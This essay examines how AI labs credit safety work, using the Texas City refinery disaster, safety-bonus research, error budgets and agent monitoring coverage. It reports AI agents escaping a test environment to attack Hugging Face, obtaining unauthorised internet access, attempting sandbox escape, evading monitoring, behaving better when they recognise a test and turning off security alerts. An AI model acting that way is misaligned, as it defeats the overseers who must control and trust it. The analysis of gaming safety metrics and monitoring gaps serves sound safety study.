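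A review should have been able to credit his work. Each launch produced a dated report that anyone could read, which made his work far more visible than Hanna's. He still thought the company was too careless. He called for greater use of safety expertise from other fields and for new research into whether capable models behave well when nobody is watching. Neither change concerns promotion, and a better rating would not have answered his criticism.

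The fourth complaint is about reorganisation. Rosie Campbell worked in OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. OpenAI dissolved the team in October 2024, and she left soon afterwards. She wrote in her farewell message that she had been unsettled by some of the changes over the previous year and by the loss of many people who had shaped the company's culture.

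Something similar may have happened in July 2026. That month, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. TNW, relying on the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI then shut down its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. It says its leads for cyber risks, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

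These employees' careers depend partly on who writes their reviews. If a specialist in biological risk reports to someone whose success depends on launches, she may find it harder to get credit for advising delay. If she reports to Jain, she still has a safety specialist above her, whatever the team is called. TNW also gives a decent argument for spreading specialists across teams, since warnings from a central team can fail to reach the engineers who could act on them. A specialist who works beside those engineers might have more influence and more colleagues who can vouch for her.

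But TNW, citing the *Financial Times*, says the repeated changes have frustrated staff. Ali and colleagues also found that frequent reorganisations were a problem for the responsible-AI staff they interviewed.

### The missing promotion case

None of these complaints involves a lab refusing someone a promotion because of safety work. Lynch described such a refusal over maintenance work at Google, including his rating and the committee's reasons. A comparable account from a frontier lab would include the level the person sought, what the reviewers objected to and, ideally, how they treated a colleague with a similar record in product work.

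Resignations can't fill this gap. Leike ran a team and David Robinson led the work on important public documents, so both already had some responsibility. They could have had excellent reviews and still left because they disagreed with what the company was doing. Someone whose career did stall might have left quietly, or moved to a product team and prospered.

Such an account might also exist without being public. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never enforced this term, and it released former staff from it. Reviews are also confidential, and few people want to publish that a committee turned them down. The lack of a public account is therefore only weak evidence that this never happens, but we don't know that it does.

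### Three dismissals in October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety and alignment: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI for dangerous capabilities and had independently examined the attack.

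KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the three fired employees called the stated reasons a pretext and believed OpenAI was punishing them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he had never shared company secrets. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports her reply that the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

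OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their contact with METR. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the recommendations the three had made in a letter to the company's safety leadership. OpenAI has not published the details of the violations, so outsiders can't tell which side is right.

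The dispute was about dismissal, and neither side said a performance review was involved. It could still change what colleagues expect. The three, who had an obvious interest in saying so, wrote in their letter that current employees had become afraid to speak.

Even a small fear of dismissal could matter when so much money is at stake. Suppose an engineer would lose $1 million in shares if OpenAI dismissed her, and she thinks that pressing a safety concern would raise the chance of dismissal by one percentage point. Pressing it then has an expected cost of $10,000, before counting lost salary or the trouble of finding a new job. She could have this fear even if she doesn't believe OpenAI punished the three for their views, because she can't tell which conversations with outsiders the company would consider a violation. Clearer rules would help with that, whoever was right about the dismissals.

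In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, KJZZ reports. The letter shows that many employees were worried and spoke up. It is weaker evidence of what happens to an employee who objects alone to a particular launch, because signing a letter with 1,000 others is much safer than being the only person to sign a memo.

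### Safety staff who got ahead

Some safety jobs at labs also pay very well. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from a safety role at Anthropic. He led the team for about five months before the July reorganisation, and now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. TNW calls the new job narrower but probably harder, and there is no sign that OpenAI meant it as a demotion.

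Jain was a safety researcher at OpenAI before she became its head of safety. Her career shows that safety work can lead to a senior post there, but not how often it does, since any company with a safety department has someone in charge of it. If a lab had three senior posts for 100 safety staff and 60 for 1,000 product engineers, some people in both groups would reach senior posts, but a product engineer would have twice the chance.

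Publishing can help safety researchers get hired, as it can other researchers. Korbak, then at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni, then at the non-profit Apollo Research, were listed first on a much-discussed 2025 paper on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models. OpenAI later hired both. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued similar work there. The competition for researchers that led OpenAI to pay its 2025 bonuses therefore gives well-known safety researchers some protection, because if one lab undervalues them, another may hire them.

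Hanna doesn't have this protection, because other labs can't inspect her filter. The careers of Leike, Korbak and Balesni are good evidence that labs value safety research with a public record, but they provide almost no evidence about how labs treat people who maintain safeguards.

Anthropic's seven founders did best of all. They hold a combined fortune of about $200 billion, split almost evenly, as Gerut reports in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (2026). Two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on safety problems in AI. But the founders became rich by owning a company that sells AI models, which is not a reward an employee can get from a review. Gerut also says the founders' pay follows a philosophy of parity. If a lab paid all its engineers about the same amount, they would have less reason to drop checks in favour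 of launches, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The founders' nearly equal shares don't show whether Anthropic pays its staff this way.

### Paused training and redirected engineers

Labs have sometimes given up time and product work for safety, which is evidence that they care about more than launches. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks on models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant amount of research related to cyber attacks and to Astra, OpenAI's next model, would stay paused until it met a tougher security standard. The same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

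A pause can also make safety staff more visible for a while. When research can't restart until it meets a security standard, the researchers need the security engineers, and an engineer who gets the work running again has a result with a specific date, which everyone was waiting for. In a calibration meeting, that result would look a lot like a launch. But keeping the new controls effective afterwards is much like maintaining Hanna's filter, and the researchers may go back to seeing that work as an obstacle.

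The company's leaders decided to pause after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, when the harm was no longer hypothetical. The decision shows what they were willing to give up in a crisis, but not whether anyone who had called for stronger controls before the attack got credit for doing so.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) describes the company's reforms. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, strengthened the isolation of its test environments and expanded its monitoring. It was also writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a training run or approve its restart. The post does not mention performance reviews, promotion or pay. Microsoft, by contrast, made security part of every employee's review within months of the Cyber Safety Review Board's criticism.

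OpenAI may have had good reasons not to start with performance reviews. Stronger isolation can stop an agent whether or not the engineer who built the isolation gets promoted, and a new review criterion wouldn't have affected anyone's rating for months. But the new controls will need years of maintenance by people whose work will be assessed in performance reviews.

One of the reforms could protect individuals even though it isn't about reviews. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An engineer who stops an expensive run can now say that she followed the rule, whereas before she might have had to defend a personal judgement. But if she pauses ten runs in half a year and eight turn out to have been harmless, a manager who counts the delays will think she did badly, even though she did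 exactly what the company asked. OpenAI would have to tell its managers whether to judge her by the delays or by whether she followed the rule.

The post also describes a case that would test how a lab gives credit. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the team's discovery was, and the attack on Hugging Face began less than a week later. OpenAI now says it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

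Whoever made that observation in May had done valuable safety work, and a reviewer could see this from the attack itself, without estimating the probability of a rare event. If the observer also pressed colleagues to act, a review could credit that too. But it could just as easily blame the whole team for failing to stop the attack. OpenAI doesn't say in the post what happened to the people involved.

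Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers offers a better chance to measure an effect on promotions. Suppose 15% of them, or about 22 people, would have been promoted in an ordinary year. Chance alone would then produce 13 or fewer promotions in the year after the move only about 2% of the time. Promotions might still have slowed because the engineers were learning a new job, so Anthropic should also compare them with engineers who moved between product teams at the same time.

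## What goes wrong when staff are rewarded for good safety numbers?

A lab that wanted Hanna's work to count could tie part of her bonus to a safety number, such as how many incidents her team records. She would then have a figure to show in her calibration meeting. But she could improve it by preventing incidents or by recording fewer of them, and recording fewer is usually easier. BP paid staff at its Texas City refinery partly for a low injury rate, and two investigations later examined what that rate did not measure.

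### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at the refinery restarted a unit that made ingredients for gasoline, after a month of maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. An instrument showed a level of about 8 feet when it was 158 feet, and the high-level alarm did not go off. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a 113-foot stack. BP had never connected the stack to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely. A cloud of vapour formed on the ground, and an idling diesel truck probably ignited it.

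The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. All of the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the equipment.

Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a visiting senior executive that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". This rate is the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers that are serious enough that employers must record them. By then, a burst pipe had caused a $30 million fire that year, and a contractor had died in a fall. Two more workers died in September. Deaths hardly affected the rate, because BP counted a death the same as an injury and the official US version left deaths out.

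Cost targets made up half of the site's bonus formula and safety made up a tenth. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in the formula was the recordable injury rate, so it did not reward employees for making sure the tower's instruments worked. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance "may be the best ever". He also credited their safety efforts with persuading a senior executive to raise the site's bonus scores, even though three people had died there in 2004.

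### What the injury rate left out

Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents in a plant, which takes different work from preventing everyday injuries. The refinery had about 1,800 BP employees. If 1 in 100 had a recordable injury each year, there would be 18 injuries, mostly from things like slips, cuts and strains. Gloves, handrails and seat belts might cut that to nine, which would be worth doing. But these measures would not fix a faulty level instrument, and there would still be nine reported injuries whether or not the refinery's tower was about to overflow.

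Other figures showed that process safety was getting worse. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, found that incidents in which hazardous material escaped from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked these figures but didn't use them to set anyone's pay. A BP safety executive told the Chemical Safety Board that leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. The improved injury rates may have done more damage by reassuring the people who could have paid for repairs than through any effect on workers' behaviour.

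The escapes, like injuries and near misses, are lagging indicators, which measure failures that have already happened. Leading indicators measure whether safeguards are in place and working, for example whether inspections happen on time. Both investigations recommended that BP use both kinds. A leading indicator can give a warning before anything escapes, but someone has to choose the right safeguard to check, and lagging indicators can reveal a wrong choice.

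The refinery's bonus formula once included a leading indicator, the share of process-safety tasks (such as repairs recommended after an audit) that the refinery completed. In 2002 it completed 95%. The refinery removed the measure from the formula in 2003, and by 2004 the figure was 79%. The refinery's process-safety manager linked the drop to the removal.

If he was right, the bonus had led staff to do useful work. But the refinery was also under pressure to cut costs, which could have slowed repairs anyway. Some of the earlier 95% may also have existed only on paper, because investigators found that staff often ticked off safety steps that nobody had carried out.

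### Why incidents went unreported

The unit's stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years. Three of these releases weren't in any BP database, and BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the level instrument. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't look for it in the computer records.

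A refinery business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". In 2004 the refinery's head had stepped up punishment for breaking safety rules. Workers told consultants that they felt blamed when they got hurt. By the end of 2004, the site had carried out only 33% of the actions its incident investigations had recommended, so reporting a problem often achieved little anyway.

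The Baker Panel surveyed staff at all five of BP's US refineries. Only 47% of Texas City employees in jobs related to process safety disagreed with the statement that workers don't bother to report minor process incidents, compared with 77% at the Cherry Point refinery in Washington State.

Neither investigation shows that anyone hid an incident to protect a bonus. The closest evidence is a warning in BP's own inquiry into the 2004 fire that the refinery's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes". The explosion had many other causes, including worn-out equipment, budget cuts, and operators who had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. Texas City is strong evidence that a company can mistake a low injury rate for safety, but much weaker evidence that bonuses make people hide injuries.

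### Bonuses and missing injuries

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, estimated in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012) that 25% of US manufacturers ran safety incentive programmes. It found only six studies of their effects. Two of these examined whether the programmes affected injury reporting, and both concluded that they did not, but several experts told the Office that rewards for a low injury rate could discourage people from reporting. Two studies are too few to settle the question, but they are a good reason not to treat the experts' view as proven.

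Employers' records clearly miss many injuries. Rosenman and colleagues (2006) compared several sets of records in Michigan and estimated that the national survey of employers missed between 61% and 68% of work-related injuries and illnesses. Some of these cases were outside the survey's scope, and employers may have misunderstood the rules, so the estimate doesn't measure dishonesty.

*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from the same project. Contractors left out 47% of the injuries they should have recorded when their staff thought the company took safety seriously, and 81% when their staff thought it didn't. If one contractor of each kind had 100 such injuries, the better one would record 53 and the worse one 19, so a bonus for low numbers would go to the worse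 one.

In a study of industrial workers by Pransky and colleagues (1999), fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% said that one had made them lose time at work or restricted what they could do. Workers feared reprisals or regarded pain as a normal part of the job. Pransky's team concluded from interviews that safety incentives also indirectly discouraged reporting, but they didn't compare these workers with similar ones who had no incentives.

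Senior managers decide how money is spent, though they seldom decide whether a minor injury gets reported. In *Risky Rewards* (2015), Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen examine company bonuses in hazardous industries. Managers tended to deny that a bonus changed how they worked, but Hopkins and Maslen concluded that bonuses draw attention to whatever they measure. So they object mainly to the choice of measure. A bonus for low injury rates directs attention to slips and falls, and share awards that pay out over a few years give an executive little reason to worry about a disaster that may be decades away.

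Some incentives seem to work. Komaki, Barwick and Scott (1978) had observers record how often staff at a bakery worked safely. When staff received feedback and praise, the share of work they did safely rose from 70% to 96% in one department and from 78% to 99% in another. Both figures fell back when the feedback stopped, which suggests the feedback caused the rise. Staff couldn't improve the figures by not reporting problems, because the observers did the counting.

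At two open-pit mines, miners earned trading stamps for avoiding injuries and for safety suggestions that the mine adopted. They lost stamps if they or others in their group got hurt, or if they failed to report an accident. Fox, Hopkins and Anger (1987) found that working days lost to injury fell a great deal after the scheme began and stayed lower for years. The group penalty gave miners a reason to hide injuries, though the penalty for failing to report counteracted it. Days lost are also harder to hide than minor injuries. The mines didn't select participants at random, so other changes may have helped.

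### Twenty incidents recorded as eight

Suppose a lab has 20 security incidents a year and staff report 80% of them, so its records show 16. The lab introduces a bonus for low counts, and reporting falls to 40%. The records now show eight incidents, an apparent 50% improvement, although the lab is no safer. The table adds two cases in which the true number of incidents also changes.

| | Real incidents | Share reported | Recorded incidents | Apparent change |
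|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 20 | 80% | 16 | – |
| After the bonus, same safety | 20 | 40% | 8 | 50% better |
| After the bonus, worse safety | 30 | 40% | 12 | 25% better |
| No bonus, better safety and full reporting | 16 | 100% | 16 | None |

In the last row, the lab has prevented a fifth of its incidents and persuaded staff to report all the others, but the number of recorded incidents is the same as at the start. A manager who judged teams by recorded incidents would prefer the team in the third row.

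Incidents can go unreported without anyone lying. An engineer may decide that an odd event was a test error, or fix it without opening a ticket. A group bonus adds pressure from colleagues. Suppose each of 20 people on a team gets $2,000 if the team records no more than ten incidents in a year. Reporting an eleventh would cost the person who reports it $2,000 and the whole team $40,000.

The lab also loses the information it needs to prevent the next incident. In the second row, it can learn from only 8 incidents instead of 16, and staff are most likely to hide the ones that would embarrass somebody.

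### Four numbers a lab might reward

A lab might also put measures other than incident counts in a bonus formula or a promotion packet. Each measure below has legitimate uses, but staff can easily improve the number without making anyone safer.

| Measure | Cheapest way to improve the number | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident count | Report fewer events or define "incident" more narrowly | Search the logs independently |
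| Attack success rate | Test against weak or familiar attacks | Have outsiders design new attacks |
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | Refuse anything that sounds suspicious | Count refusals of harmless requests too |
| Safety benchmark score | Train a more capable model, or train on similar questions | Compare with equally capable models on unseen questions |

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards. If 10 of 100 attacks work, Hanna's rate is 10%. She could halve it by adding 100 old attacks that the filter already blocks, and then report a better result on a larger test. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against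 most of them. The people who built the defences may have tested them in good faith, but a weak test makes a defence look better than it is whether or not anyone intended that.

It is easy to achieve a high refusal rate if nobody counts the harmless requests a model refuses. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) includes 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. Later models may do much better, but staff rewarded for high refusal rates still have an incentive to make models refuse too much.

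Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests to Hanna's chatbot are harmful. She makes the filter stricter, so that it blocks 95% of harmful requests instead of 90%, and 3% of harmless ones instead of 1%. It now blocks five more harmful requests and about 2,000 more harmless ones. That might be a good trade if the five concerned biological weapons, but a reviewer who sees only the rise from 90% to 95% can't judge whether it was. A product team rewarded for few refusals would instead be tempted to let the chatbot answer nearly everything.

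A less obvious weakness of safety benchmarks is that scores can rise just because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with a general capability score based on standard tests. On many of the safety benchmarks, more capable models scored better. A lab could therefore train a larger model for commercial reasons and present the higher score as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

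The progress may still be real, since a model that knows more might give fewer dangerously wrong answers. But the safety team shouldn't get credit for improvement that would have happened without its work. Suppose a new model scores 70 on a safety benchmark, up from 50, and other models of the same capability average 68. A reviewer should credit the safety team with closer to 2 points than 20.

A good score can also be misleading because models can sometimes recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the rate of covert action by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models behaved better when they recognised a situation as a test, so the improvement in ordinary use may have been smaller. A team paid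 for a low score on such a test would have little reason to make it more realistic.

### When a rising count is good news

Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared drug errors across hospital nursing units. Units whose nurses rated their leaders and working relationships more highly had more recorded errors. The most likely explanation is that nurses in these units felt freer to talk about mistakes. The study covered only a few units, but its result is a reason to be wary of ranking teams by recorded errors.

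Frontier labs may now have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Asianet Newsable says OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models tried to do things like bypass guardrails or evade monitoring. The figure is second-hand, and one of the article's headings gives it only as "thousands". The article doesn't define an incident or give an earlier total for comparison, so readers can't tell whether models are behaving worse or the labs are searching harder. Both could be true, since models have become more capable and OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack.

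Suppose a lab's models cause 1,000 incidents in a quarter, and its monitoring catches 5% of them, or 50. The lab then builds a monitor that catches 60%, while better training reduces the actual number of incidents to 800. The lab now records 480 incidents, nearly ten times as many as before, even though its models caused 20% fewer. A manager who rewarded low counts would penalise both the people who built the monitor and the people who improved the training.

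If the lab has kept its old logs, it can run the new monitor on them. The monitor should find about 600 incidents in the earlier quarter, and comparing 600 with 480 shows the true 20% fall. The lab can also stage incidents to measure how many the monitor catches. If it catches 30 of 50 staged incidents, it probably catches about 60% of real ones, provided the staged incidents resemble the real ones.

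A rate from a fixed number of test runs avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on whether anyone chooses to report. According to the article, Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic can repeat the test on its next model. But models and the people who train them can become familiar with a fixed test, so a lower rate next year would be stronger evidence of improvement if a new test also showed a decline.

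### What a lab can safely reward

When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that labs should operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Aviation has a useful way to encourage reporting. US pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't fine them or suspend their licence for it, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. Pilots therefore have a personal reason to report a mistake that nobody else may have noticed.

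A lab could go further and give credit for a useful report in the reporter's next review. It shouldn't simply count reports, or it will get a lot of trivial ones. Texas City staff filed 48,000 safety observations in 2004 under a programme that focused mostly on how individuals worked and usually didn't cover process safety. A manager should ask whether a report revealed something new and led to a repair, and whether someone other than the repairer has tested the repair. Hanna could then get credit for reporting a hole in her own filter. A bonus for low counts would give her a reason to hide it.

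The lab should also measure whether its safeguards work. For Hanna, it might record how many scheduled attack tests her team ran, how long known tricks stayed unblocked and how quickly someone answered serious alerts. These measures can show good work even in a half-year with no incidents. People can game them too, for instance by running the easiest tests first or closing an alert without reading it.

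Someone outside the team therefore has to audit the figures. BP's Cherry Point refinery told the Baker Panel that it had no overdue equipment inspections in 2002, but a BP audit that year found 81 vessels, 37 tanks and 89 safety valves past their inspection dates. Fear is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because Cherry Point had the most positive safety culture of the five refineries. The refinery may have caught up by the end of the year or counted overdue inspections differently.

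The way a refinery counts overdue inspections can change how much it appears to have improved. BP's Whiting refinery in Indiana tracked overdue inspections of the same pipes in two ways. Between 2004 and 2005, the number of piping systems with an overdue inspection fell 72%, from 881 to 250, while the number of individual overdue measurement points fell only 14%, from 60,030 to 51,870. A manager whose bonus depended on improvement would have a reason to choose the first measure. BP also had to correct Whiting's inspection data more than once, so even these figures may not be reliable.

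An auditor can estimate how many incidents staff left out by comparing two independent records, much as Rosenman's team did with injuries. Suppose staff report eight incidents, an automatic monitor finds ten, and four appear in both records. Staff reported four of the monitor's ten, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20. With numbers this small, the estimate could easily be wrong by half. It will also be too low if staff and the monitor both tend to catch the most obvious incidents.

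If safety measures are left out of pay altogether, bonuses reward only cost and output, as BP's mostly did. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that staff would then neglect safety. The Baker Panel wanted BP to reward good process-safety performance and impose consequences for poor performance. By the time the panel reported, BP had begun to include better process-safety measures in its bonus schemes.

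The evidence better supports a narrower rule that pay shouldn't depend on any total staff can lower by not reporting incidents. A lab would still use incident counts to find problems, but not to set bonuses. Pay could instead depend on results that staff can't improve by staying silent, such as how a safeguard performs when outsiders attack it, or whether an inspector finds a repair working six months later. A team's reliability target needs the same care if the team decides what counts as a failure.

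Outside inspection costs money, and inspectors can miss things or grow friendly with the people they inspect. A lab also can't stop managers from noticing a high incident count, even if the bonus formula ignores it. An employee who has seen her manager lose his temper over the last incident will still hesitate to report another.

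## Can error budgets make safety work visible?

Google's reliability engineers had much the same problem as Hanna. Nobody thanked them when a website stayed up, and their colleagues kept wanting to release changes that might bring it down. So Google had both groups agree in advance how much failure was acceptable, and stopped launches when a service exceeded that limit.

### From an indicator to a launch freeze

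A team first chooses an indicator of how well the service works for its users, such as the share of requests that succeed. It then sets a service-level objective (SLO), a numerical target for that indicator over a given period. The error budget is the amount of failure the target permits, so an SLO of 99.9% gives a budget of 0.1%. A written policy sets out what the team must do once it has used up the budget.

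Google doesn't aim for 100% reliability. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that extreme reliability makes new features slower and more expensive to build, while users hardly notice the difference because their phone network fails more often than the service. A Google speaker in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* says the cost rises exponentially as reliability approaches 100%.

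Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so an SLO of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure.

| SLO | Failure allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes |
| 99.5% | 3 hours 36 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out Google's rules for an imaginary online game. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all releases except fixes for security problems and the most urgent faults. The team must work on reliability if its own bug or mistake caused the excess, but may keep developing features if the cause was, for example, a company-wide network failure. Any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation and at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

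The policy is explicitly not meant as a punishment. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so halting changes helps protect users.

### A month over budget

Maya, another invented engineer at Hanna's lab, looks after its chatbot's reliability. The SLO is 99.9% over the past 30 days, and the lab has adopted a policy like Thurgood's.

| Day | What happens | Minutes lost | Minutes left |
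|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A faulty release takes the chatbot down | 12 | 31.2 |
| 11 | A database fails | 6 | 25.2 |
| 19 | A new feature overloads the servers | 31 | −5.8 |

The day-4 outage uses 28% of the budget, so the team has to investigate it. On day 19 the budget runs out and launches stop, including a voice feature the product team had planned to release on day 22. On day 34 the first outage is more than 30 days old and no longer counts. The chatbot is then back within its SLO, with 37 minutes lost, and the voice feature goes out 12 days late.

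Google Cloud (2018) recommends counting over the most recent days in this way so that the team's reaction depends less on the date of an outage. If the lab started a new budget every calendar month, exceeding it on the 29th would stop launches for only a day or two.

Maya has been asking since spring for time to build staged releases, which try each change on 1% of users first. Releases caused 43 of the 49 lost minutes, and the product team can't launch anything, so its engineers are now helping her. If the lab counts failed requests instead of minutes, a 31-minute failure that affects 1% of users will use up only about 19 seconds of the budget.

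### Maya's next review

Without an SLO, Maya could write in her self-assessment that the chatbot had been stable, but a reviewer might reasonably wonder whether her work was the reason. With one, she can write that releases used 43 minutes of the error budget before her change and have used an average of four minutes a month since. A manager from billing can understand that quickly in a calibration meeting.

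The product and reliability teams also agreed on the target before anyone knew who would miss it, so Maya doesn't have to estimate how bad an outage would be or persuade reviewers that 43 minutes is too much. The agreement specifies who has to act when the chatbot misses its target.

The freeze also gives Maya's colleagues a stake in her work. The head of the voice project has just lost 12 days and knows that staged releases make another freeze less likely. If he sits in her calibration meeting, he has a selfish reason to say that her work matters.

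These advantages depend on outages being fairly common. One quiet month could be luck, but after six months with two or three releases a week, a large fall in lost minutes is hard to attribute to luck. The budget also doesn't guarantee her a promotion. Thurgood's policy doesn't mention performance reviews, and Google's promotion rules were a separate system with their own definition of impact.

### Do companies enforce the freeze?

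Maya's influence disappears if an executive lets the voice feature launch on day 22 anyway. That decision might be reasonable, for instance if the lab has promised the feature to a large customer. But if executives approve every such exception, the product team will soon stop worrying about the budget.

Google does seem to stop launches at times. Google Cloud warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the unreleased changes build up and almost inevitably lead to a series of broken releases. It says it has seen this happen. A long freeze could therefore cause a service to exceed its error budget again, which gives managers a sensible reason to shorten it.

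Google has also published a more lenient rule. In a set of practice scenarios from Google Cloud, an automatic alert first warns the reliability engineers, who ask the developers for help if they need it. The engineers block releases only when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the root cause. Under this rule, Maya's lab could have launched the voice feature on time if it had already worked out why the servers were overloaded.

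Nobody seems to have published figures on how often companies waive a freeze, and named cases are hard to find, probably because executives have little reason to publicise them. *SLO and Error Budget Execution Manual* (2026), on the personal blog youngju.dev, claims that in most organisations the SLO ends up on a dashboard and doesn't influence releases. That may be right, but it includes no data to support the claim.

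*SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) found that 46% of survey respondents' companies used SLOs. Of these, 40% had used them for a year or less, and half rarely or never revised them. The survey is six years old, and Google, which invented the method, helped to produce it. It also shows only that companies had targets, which is much easier than stopping a launch because a target was missed.

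A lab that adopted error budgets could record every waiver and the executive who approved it. If executives had granted five of the last six waiver requests, reviewers would know that Maya's error budget gave her no real power over launches.

### Monitoring 99.5% of agent runs

Some AI safeguards fit the same method. Suppose Hanna's lab runs AI agents 100,000 times a month, and a monitor checks what they do. The lab sets an SLO that the monitor must check 99.5% of runs, so 500 runs a month may go unmonitored. Once 500 runs have gone unmonitored, the lab stops giving agents to new teams or connecting them to new tools until coverage recovers.

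Hanna takes charge of the monitor. One month a team connects a new coding tool to the agents but not to the monitor, and 420 runs go unchecked before she notices. Ordinary faults leave another 130 unchecked. The total exceeds the error budget by 50 runs, so the lab stops expanding, which gives the team that forgot the connection a good reason to help her repair it. At her next review she can show that coverage has risen from 99.45% to 99.8%, without having to prove that any of the unchecked runs would have caused a disaster.

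A monitor can't count runs it missed, so the lab needs to count them independently, perhaps from the records of the computers the runs use. The lab also has to decide which runs belong in the total, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how much that decision matters.

Earlier that year, OpenAI had reported monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. An SLO covering only coding traffic could have shown nearly perfect results for the month of the attack.

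A percentage target also allows more unmonitored runs as use grows. At a million runs a month, an SLO of 99.5% allows 5,000. The same target would apply to an agent that sorts email and one that can reach the internet, so the lab would need a stricter target for its riskiest runs.

Unmonitored runs may also be more dangerous than average. If 1 in 10,000 runs contains serious misbehaviour and monitoring gaps are random, there is about a 5% chance that 500 unmonitored runs include such a run. But gaps may not be random, because agents can cause them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that a user had told not to send Slack messages. It applied the instruction to monitoring notifications too and turned off security alerts. The lab should therefore investigate why a run went unmonitored, even when the number of unmonitored runs is within budget.

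### OpenAI's monitoring since August 2026

OpenAI widened its monitoring after the attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company said it now required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as its Sol model. Since 7 August it had also monitored every use of its more capable Astra model with tools.

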